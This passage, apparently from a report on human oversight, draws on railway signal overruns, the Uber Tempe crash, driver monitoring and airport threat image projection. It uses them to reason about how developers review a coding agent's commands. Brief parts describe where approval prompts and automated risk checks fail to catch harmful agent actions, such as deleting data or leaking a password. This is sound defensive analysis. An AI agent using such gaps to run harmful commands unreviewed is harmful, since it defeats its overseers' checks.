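A delay of 42 seconds was not unusual. The ATSB collected 18 cases, from Arc's network and a similar network, in which a driver had completely missed a red signal. In 16 of them the controller took more than 30 seconds to call, and the median was 91 seconds. In four investigations on other networks where the times of emergency calls are known, controllers took between 6 and 17 seconds to call, with a median of 9. These four cases show that people can respond in the time available at Jumperkine, but they are too few to show that a different rule or better training made those controllers faster.

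Slow calls had also worked before. In the Beckwith overrun four months earlier, on the same network, the controller called after 31 seconds. The call prompted the driver to brake, and he or she stopped 895 metres short of a stationary ore train. But the ore train was about 2.5 km beyond the signal, three times as far as the train at Jumperkine. Anyone who judged the response by its result would have concluded that 31 seconds was fast enough.

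### "7MP5, control"

The controller's first call consisted of the train's number and the word "control", which is how a controller opens a routine conversation. The driver would have had to answer, and the controller would then have had to explain the problem, before anyone mentioned stopping. By then an emergency call would not have helped the driver, who had applied the emergency brake seven seconds earlier, but it would have mattered for everyone else nearby.

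The controller did not know that the trains had collided and called the driver four more times over the next four and a half minutes. The grain train's crew had felt a bump and were trying to trace a fault alarm, unaware that a train had passed the red signal behind them. The third train was approaching on the next track. At 02:05 the controller asked its driver to get the attention of 7MP5's driver, but did not mention the red signal. The third train passed the wreck two minutes later, and its driver made the first emergency call. The wreckage had come to rest clear of that track, probably because of the curve in the line.

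If the controller had broadcast an emergency when the alarm appeared, the grain train's crew could have connected the bump with the overrun, and the third train could have stopped well short of the wreck.

Arc changed its procedures over the next three years:

- From February 2020, controllers had to make an emergency call if an overrunning train might endanger other trains or track workers.
- By August 2020, all of them had taken a course on emergency radio calls.
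- In 2022 Arc appointed a trainer and opened the simulation centre, where each controller was to spend at least one day a year. That September, red-signal alarms got their own sound.
- In November 2022 Arc removed the phrase "at risk" from the rule, because it left the controller to judge which trains were in danger. Controllers must now tell every train at or approaching the place to stop.

The ATSB was satisfied with these changes but noted that they still did not explicitly require controllers to act immediately. It reported no response times from afterward, so the effect of the changes is unknown.

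Arc also tried to keep trains out of this position. Controllers must now hold a following train at the previous station where possible, or else warn its driver by radio and get an acknowledgement. On the night of the accident, the controller had told the grain train's crew 26 minutes beforehand that they would have to stop at Jumperkine. The driver of the third train overheard this on the open channel. Nobody knows whether 7MP5's driver also heard it, because no one was required to check.

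The ATSB had criticised another Australian track operator's procedures on the same point after an overrun at Gloucester, New South Wales, in 2008. The controller there had worked out from the screen that the train was stationary, and took a phone call about another matter 22 seconds after the alarm. In March 2019, at Wagga Wagga, a controller for the same operator took about 66 seconds to call a train that went on to pass two more red signals. That train and an oncoming one stopped about 2.5 km apart. The operator began requiring an emergency response in June 2019, six months before Jumperkine.

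### Waiting to see at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an incoming express head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 500, according to RSSB's *Taking control*.

An alarm went off at the signalling centre in Slough, but the signaller did not act for about 18 seconds. Railway Gazette reported that he waited to see whether the train would stop before it reached the express's track, as eight other trains had done after passing the same signal at red since 1993. But this driver was accelerating, believing the signal was clear. When the signaller realised the train was not stopping, he turned a signal to red in front of the express and radioed an emergency stop message to the commuter train, according to The Independent. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, could not determine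 whether the message arrived before the crash, because the signallers' evidence was so poor.

A controller who remembers eight safe stops may overestimate how strongly they show that the next driver will stop. If three in ten of the drivers who passed that signal at red would have kept going, eight in a row would still stop about 6% of the time. Waiting also uses up the time in which a message could help, and an unnecessary message to a train that is already stopping does very little harm.

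Cullen mainly criticised management. He found a "dangerously complacent attitude" that passing a red signal was simply the driver's mistake, and a failure to apply the lessons of earlier incidents. The Independent reported his conclusion that, with adequate instruction and training, the signaller might well have sent the message early enough for the commuter train to stop before it reached the express's path.

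In a later analysis summarised by the ATSB, Stanton and Baber modelled the steps in handling the alarm and predicted a response time of about 19 seconds, almost exactly what the signaller took. The equipment displayed several different alarm messages on a separate screen from the track map. If the response needed 19 seconds even without deliberate waiting, training alone would have saved less time than Cullen hoped, and the signaller would also have needed a simpler display.

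### Eight thousand alarms a week in Washington

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB traced the collision to faulty track circuits, the electrical equipment that detects trains. The automatic control system had stopped detecting the stationary train and allowed the one behind it to keep moving.

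Controllers at the operations centre could speak to train operators by radio, and their computer raised alarms about faulty track circuits. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports about 5,000 alarms a week for track circuits indicating a train where the computer had worked out that there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits indicating empty track where it had worked out that there should be a train. Across the whole system, alarms averaged one every 76 seconds.

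The transit authority had adapted to this volume by classing both kinds as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The computer also created and then deleted more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week, which existed only on the display. If the track data showed no sign of a train for 30 seconds, the software removed the train from the screen without an alarm. This reduced clutter, but it could also remove a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

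*NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that, given so many routine alarms and the design of the information system, nobody could have expected the controllers to know about the impending collision or warn either operator. Even a controller who gave each alarm full attention would have had no practical way to pick out the dangerous one, so habituation would be the wrong diagnosis. Better maintenance would have helped more than closer attention. About 100 of the system's roughly 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms of both kinds, so repairing about 3% of the circuits could have removed more than half of the alarms.

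### Would drills or a stop-first rule have helped?

*Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021) lists the stages of handling an alarm as notification, acceptance, analysis and clearance. For a controller who has to stop a train, the practical questions are whether they notice that the alarm is unusual, how long they take to decide, and whether their message makes the driver brake.

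The failure in Washington was in the alerting system, and neither drills nor new orders would have fixed it. If controllers had been told to stop trains at every track-circuit alarm, the Metro would have come to a standstill within minutes. Jumperkine had a milder version of the problem because different alarms shared the same sound, and a separate sound should help to fix that.

At Ladbroke Grove, the signaller knew about the overrun but lost time deciding what to do. The same is probably true of the controller at Jumperkine, if the controller did see the alarm at once. The ATSB notes that analysing an alarm and investigating its cause often take up most of the response time. A standing order to stop the train first and investigate afterwards addresses this delay, because the controller no longer has to work out whether the driver is already braking.

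A stop-first order produces many unnecessary calls. On Arc's figures, a controller who made an emergency call after every recorded overrun would make about 88 calls for each driver who had completely missed the signal. But 976 overruns in ten years is only about two a week across the network, and in most of them the driver was probably stopping anyway. False alarms would add more calls, but Arc's figures do not show how many. If there were many, drivers might come to treat emergency calls as routine, so a stop-first order works best with an alarm that is rarely wrong. The same would apply to engineers told to halt a software agent when they get an alert.

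Drills would do more for communication. A controller who has practised the emergency wording doesn't have to compose it under pressure, and is less likely to open with a routine call or forget the other trains nearby. Drills could also speed up decisions by making a once-a-year event familiar, although the evidence for this is mainly Cullen's judgement and the four fast responses in Australia. They also take staff time, which control rooms may not have. WMSC (2020), the body that oversees safety on the Washington Metro, found that the control centre still lacked adequate training and had about as many certified controllers as five years earlier. Metro was also breaking its own rule that controllers get at least one day off a week.

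Even a fast, well-worded call may fail, because the controller usually has to rely on the driver who missed the signal to stop the train. At Hurlstone Park in Sydney in January 2013, a controller broadcast an emergency message after a freight train passed a red signal at about 2:29 a.m. One of the two drivers had fallen asleep and the other, a trainee, was not fully alert. Neither responded, and the train passed a second red signal before the trainee noticed and braked. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues recommend that the dangerous situation should trigger automatic braking, without first waiting to see whether a person responds to a warning.

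## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

If the software in Uber's self-driving test cars detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it held off braking for one second while it checked the danger and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

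### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's equipment, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road. The times in this table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
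| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to "other", an unknown object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path and begins the one-second hold on braking | |
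| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely encountered people doing so and had trained for it. The car slowed a little before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

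Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no activity at the time. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

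The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure is for a driver who first saw her as the car came out of a bend, 74 metres from her. That figure may be slightly low, because the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, so the driver would have had 2.7 seconds before needing to brake. When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 19 metres from Herzberg, and even instant full braking would not quite have stopped it before it reached her.

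### How attention became the last defence

Uber's software held back emergency braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the hold, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. In signal detection terms, Uber set a strict criterion for emergency braking and relied on the safety driver to catch the dangers the software missed. But the car gave no alert when the hold began, so the driver had to notice those dangers unaided.

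The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham, a British research group, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

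Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to the driver, who had to look away from the road to log events. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB pointed out that a second person could have spotted a hazard and would also have reminded the driver to watch the road.

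Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash she looked down about once every eight seconds, so a supervisor who watched almost any minute of the final stretch would have noticed. If she had done the same on earlier shifts, occasional random checks would probably have caught her.

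### Complacency and blame

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the car. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of effective measures against complacency, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs.

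Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts for drivers, cites an earlier study that attributed reduced monitoring partly to drivers' assumption that the automation would not fail. Complacency is therefore a plausible explanation, but the NTSB inferred it from her behaviour and had no separate measure of how much she trusted the car. She had placed the phone in the console before setting off, which looks more like a habit or a plan than a lapse.

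The crash is poor evidence that vigilance declines over a shift. Vasquez had been on duty in the car for about 45 minutes, and her longest glance away came only about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. She had started a video at the beginning of her watch, before long monitoring could have worn down her attention. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue.

Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanor if she completed the probation. The crash followed not only Vasquez's choice to watch her phone but also Uber's decisions to disable the Volvo's automatic braking, remove the second crew member and leave the recordings unwatched.

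### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The previous limit had been ten hours, with a compulsory break after at most four and a half.

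After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, having changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority. Uber's software no longer delayed braking, and could brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the actual moment of impact.

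The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems, but it had no figures on whether drivers were more attentive. Testing had resumed only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so a good safety record there would have proved little about any single measure. The case for the braking changes is the clearest because they would have helped that night whatever Vasquez was doing. Shorter shifts would have made no difference, since she was only 45 minutes into hers. A second person would probably have objected to the television show, although the Beresfield crew shows that two people can both miss a danger.

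### Can a camera tell whether a driver is paying attention?

Many ordinary cars now have partial automation, or Level 2, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Some of these cars check on the driver through the steering wheel, which invites the same reflexive responses as a vigilance button. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they triggered 3,858 attention warnings in just over 19,300 km with the automation on, or about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that a nudge was enough because the car relied entirely on a steering-wheel sensor.

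A check by a camera that tracks the driver's gaze is harder to pass by reflex, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can still do so. Both crashes, described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. BlueCruise warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back restarted the timer. In principle, a driver could look elsewhere 96% of the time without getting a warning.

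In San Antonio, Texas, one of these cars hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The system warned the Ford's driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The warnings evidently got him to look up, since each alert stopped, but he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each. Between these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

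The Philadelphia driver's car hit two stationary vehicles at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing the drivers of both. For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windscreen. A still image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver look at a phone in that position, the system classified his gaze as on the road. But she was also impaired by alcohol, so the crash can't show how much the phone or the monitoring contributed. Newsday reported in March 2026 that she was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence.

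Stricter rules could correct some of this. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds in any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded the ten-second total. In Tempe, a warning set at three seconds would have sounded about three seconds before the impact, leaving Vasquez a little under two seconds to look up, understand and brake. A warning at Ford's five-second limit would have sounded at about the moment she looked up anyway. The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. In March, the NTSB was still urging US regulators to set a standard.

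Better gaze tracking can limit how long drivers look away, but it cannot show whether they are thinking about the road. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues as evidence that drivers may see a hazard and still expect the car to deal with it. A gaze tracker would record those drivers as attentive. Two fatal crashes also cannot show how often monitoring works, because crash investigations don't include drivers whom a warning saved. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare how often monitored and unmonitored drivers respond to a hazard that the automation misses.

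Drivers may stay more engaged if they keep part of the task. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study in which Volvo drivers became less attentive when the car both steered and controlled its speed. When the car controlled only its speed, they were less likely to disengage than when driving manually. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which found that drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with newer systems, which could steer for longer, than with the same manufacturer's older systems.

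Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Their owners were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This was a survey, though, and people who like to steer may choose such cars. It also didn't measure attention.

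### What carries over to agents

Nineteen minutes before the crash, Uber's system warned Vasquez that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but the system did not alert her to Herzberg until it was too late. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also found that people busy with a tablet shifted their attention when the car signaled them to take over.

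An approval checkpoint provides that prompt and then waits, so approving actions has no equivalent of reaction times or of Uber's rule that drivers keep their hands hovering over the wheel. But being prompted doesn't guarantee good judgement, as Anthropic's testers showed.

Vasquez's role more closely resembles that of a developer who turns off the approval prompts and watches the agent work, often while doing something else on the same screen. An agent can run several commands during a 26-second glance away. Nobody has published the share of harmful actions that such developers stop in time.

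Uber's late alert also has a counterpart in agents that ask for approval only when software judges an action risky. The software meant to warn Vasquez had itself failed to recognise the danger. Similarly, if an automated check mistakes a harmful command for a routine one, even an attentive developer never sees a prompt. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every change to the live customer database, doesn't depend on the software's judgement but produces more prompts.

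The strongest lesson from the Tempe crash is that a company should not remove an automatic protection just because a person is supposed to be paying attention, whether that person approves actions or only watches. Uber had technical reasons for switching off the Volvo's automatic braking, but it solved those problems within nine months of the crash. For a coding agent, the equivalent protections are a sandbox, a backup, and credentials that don't permit deleting customer data.

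Companies that use agents can also check on approvers more easily than Uber could check on its drivers, because software can record how long each prompt stays open before the answer. These records would show which answers came too fast for anyone to have read the command. But an approval after 20 seconds is only weak evidence that the developer read it, since they may have spent the time reading email. If a company sets a minimum time before the "yes" button works, developers may wait it out while looking at something else, as the Philadelphia driver did while facing the right way.

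## Airport X-ray screening and planted test images

The work of airport screeners, who inspect X-ray images of bags, is much closer to approving an agent's actions than a safety driver's work is. Screeners must judge every image. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of bags containing a threat well below 1%. Many airports therefore plant fake weapons in the images, partly to keep screeners attentive and partly to measure how many each person catches.

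### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of mammography, calls this effect very robust and notes that trained radiologists show it too.

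This can be explained without tiredness. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the summary of a later paper by Wolfe and Van Wert, who made targets gradually more and less common over 1,000 images. People's criterion for reporting a target shifted back and forth with the frequency, as did the time they took to decide that an image was empty, whereas tiredness would have made them steadily worse. Their sensitivity did not vary with frequency. When 98% of images contained a target, people became readier to report one, and false alarms rose.

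When weapons are rare, people therefore seem to demand more evidence before they call a doubtful object a weapon, and to stop searching sooner. Someone who checks eight objects instead of twelve saves time on every image, and if only one image in a hundred contains a weapon, stopping early rarely causes a miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students missed 32% of rare target letters hidden among similar ones. In more than half of those misses, they had never looked at the target.

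A developer can quit early in the same way by reading only the start of a long command, which may list a folder first and delete it at the end. Some misses happen because people press the wrong key, and they can catch those if they can correct their last answer. Developers seldom get that chance with a permission prompt, because the agent runs the command as soon as they approve it.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Many of those misses would then be lapses. The explanations are compatible, since a person whose mind is wandering will probably also stop searching early, but they suggest different remedies.

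### Trained officers miss rare weapons too

Wolfe's team later tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of images. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The officers found a larger share of them in the fourth set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth. Practice may explain part of the lasting improvement, because the fifth set always came last.

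Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested 71 working screeners twice, once with a weapon in half the images and once with a weapon in one image out of eight. When weapons were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, as people do when they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon. The experimenters had told them how common weapons would be, but the full effect developed only over about the first 20 minutes, as the screeners saw the frequency for themselves. Their criterion then stayed steady.

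The usual formula gave a higher d′ when weapons were rarer. Buser thinks it implausible that people get better at recognising weapons by seeing fewer of them, and attributes the result to the formula's assumption that the scores of dangerous and safe bags are equally spread out. A model in which the scores of dangerous bags varied more fitted the data better. The earlier tables on coding agents also assume equal spread, so their exact figures would change if the scores of dangerous commands varied more than those of safe ones.

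Some kinds of danger also appear less often than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a developer who has learned to stop at file deletions could easily miss a rarer command that sends a password to an outside server.

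### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of TIP data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted items and 728 screeners.

Each type of X-ray machine there had a library of about 1,000 images of bombs, guns, knives and other items, photographed from four angles. The system added the image of a randomly chosen item, at a random position, to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. Screeners logged in with a personal ID and knew that tests occurred, but not which bags contained them.

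A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the system immediately revealed whether it had planted an item. If it had, the screener inspected the bag again without the planted item, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it had not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes a message that also tells screeners when they have missed a planted item, which appears once the time for responding runs out.

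The system records each screener's hits and misses. Airports and authorities often total these every six months, and EU rules require more training for anyone whose catch rate is too low. At many airports, these screeners cannot inspect images again until they pass a test. Some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

### Twenty minutes at the screen

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016) normally limits cabin baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. During that time they usually do other checkpoint work, such as searching bags or helping passengers unpack. According to Buser, the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, and little evidence from baggage screening supports it.

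In Buser's experiment, half the screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the others worked for a full hour without a break. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and breaks did not affect detection, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

Field studies have found a small decline in the catch rate when screeners work fast. In TIP records from sessions of up to 30 minutes, Meuter and Lacherez found that the catch rate fell by two percentage points, but only among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser let 22 screeners at a European airport work for up to an hour at a time over four months. In 1,170 sessions with about 6,000 planted items, the catch rate again fell over time only when the pace was high. At every pace, screeners gradually decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence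 before flagging a bag.

However, screeners in that study could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. The data from later minutes therefore come mainly from screeners who still felt able to continue. This reasonably supports Buser's suggestion to extend the limit to 30 or 40 minutes, but only weakly supports making everyone work an hour.

A developer who answers a prompt every two and a half minutes works far more slowly than these screeners. Another developer, who complained to Salerno and colleagues about clicking every ten seconds, was answering six prompts a minute, just above the pace at which Meuter and Lacherez found a decline. Rotation might help that developer a little, but dangerous commands would be just as rare after the break.

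### Do planted tests improve detection?

Planted tests increase how often reviewers see dangerous items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms.

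Becker's team scattered the tests through the task instead. In one experiment, 81 students searched for two letters, with and without 50 planted tests among 150 ordinary images. The planted tests raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms did not rise, but they were below 2% throughout, so a modest change in criterion would have been hard to detect.

The gain depended on what the researchers planted. In another of the experiments, some students' tests all contained the same letter, and those students got no better at finding the other one. A company that plants only file deletions should therefore expect little improvement in catching leaked passwords. Becker and colleagues think planting varied weapons might still help people look for weapons in general, but they have not tested this.

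Feedback seems to matter less than how often targets are planted. Students were better at finding the frequently planted letter even when nobody told them which answers were right. Those who received feedback scored higher overall, 75% against 68%, but their advantage did not differ reliably between blocks with and without planted tests, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because without it, a person who misses a planted target will not learn from it that targets are common.

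Signal detection theory predicts a much larger effect for a coding agent, because real danger is so much rarer there. Take the reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats a missed danger as about 18 times as bad as a false block. With one dangerous request in a thousand, this person's best criterion is 3, which catches 16% of dangers. Suppose that planted tests now make up 3% of requests, and that the reviewer minds missing one as much as missing a real danger. The share of requests that call for a "no" rises about thirtyfold, to 3.1%, and the best criterion becomes

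1 + ½ ln((0.969 / 0.031) / 18) ≈ 1.28.

The catch rate rises to about 76%, but the reviewer also refuses about 10% of safe requests, or 19 a day, compared with one every four days before. Real people will probably adjust less than this, but the calculation shows that the drawback would be more refusals of safe requests. At an airport, the equivalent false alarms are bags that someone has to search by hand.

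Evidence from real checkpoints is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Airports that adopted TIP may also have made other improvements, and in the United States the performance data are secret. Planting tests may also be no better than adding a second reviewer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

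### When reviewers learn to spot the tests

Planted test images can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 threat image projection (TIP) images from their own airport. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found these problems in 65% of the images with an item planted among loose things in a tray, but in only 8% of those with an item planted inside a bag.

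Screeners could therefore score well by looking for flaws in the planted images instead of weapons. A follow-up by the same team, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), suggests that they gain little from this. Planted items at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that removing the misaligned items would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

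Familiarity with the test images is harder to rule out. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average catch rate rose over the four years to more than 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognize the images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year.

The best check is a covert test, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners at this airport caught 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests, a lower rate than for planted images. But screeners who did better on planted images also did better on covert tests. Their odds of success were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation in TIP score. Planted tests can therefore rank people reasonably well while overstating how much they would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate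 as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere.

Planted commands may be harder to make realistic than planted X-ray images of bombs. A developer who has asked an agent to fix a button will notice a request to wipe a database partly because it has nothing to do with the button. Real mistakes, like those in Anthropic's incident log, tend to arise from the task, so someone would have to write test commands that do the same.

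Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback carries its own risk, because a screener who has raised an alarm may assume that the bag is safe after learning that no test image was planted. With six tests a day and one real danger a week, about 97% of the dangerous requests that a developer sees would be tests. The developer could soon start to read "this was not a test" as "this was a false alarm", even though the command needs a second look.

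### How many tests would one reviewer need?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a reviewer catches about 15% of dangerous commands, close to the rate of Anthropic's testers, or about 50%. It plants n tests and sets a pass mark of k catches. If the tests are independent and equally hard, a reviewer with catch rate p passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

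where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With ten tests and a pass mark of four, the 15% reviewer passes 5% of the time, but the 50% reviewer fails 17% of the time. Eighteen is the smallest number of tests that keeps both errors below 5%. With a pass mark of six, the 15% reviewer then passes 4.2% of the time and the 50% reviewer fails 4.8% of the time.

For someone who sees 200 requests a day, planting tests at the airport's rate of about 3% would mean six a day. Finer questions take much longer to answer:

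| Question about one reviewer | Largest chance of error either way | Planted tests | Working days at six a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the catch rate 15% or 50%? | 5% | 18 | 3 |
| Is the catch rate 15% or 50%? | 1% | 38 | 7 |
| Is the catch rate 50% or 60%? | 5% | about 270 | 45 |
| Does it fall from 17% early in the day to 5% late? | 5% | about 300, half early and half late | 50 |

At one test a day, the first question would take 18 working days. Waiting for real dangers would take about 18 weeks, and the company would have to discover the ones the reviewer missed. A company can therefore find out within a week whether a reviewer is approving nearly everything, but would need about ten weeks to establish that the reviewer gets worse during the day. Pooling a team's results would be quicker but would show only the average.

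Airports need many more than 18 tests because they want to distinguish between screeners, most of whom catch near 90% of planted items. Buser and colleagues measured how well the tests did this by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It took roughly 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals require at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average, and ideally 0.9, which took 481. In the last six months of the data, 82% of screeners had seen too few tests for 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. A company that wanted to discipline a developer over a planted-test score would face the same difficulty, since six catches out of 18 are compatible with any true rate between about 13% and 59%.

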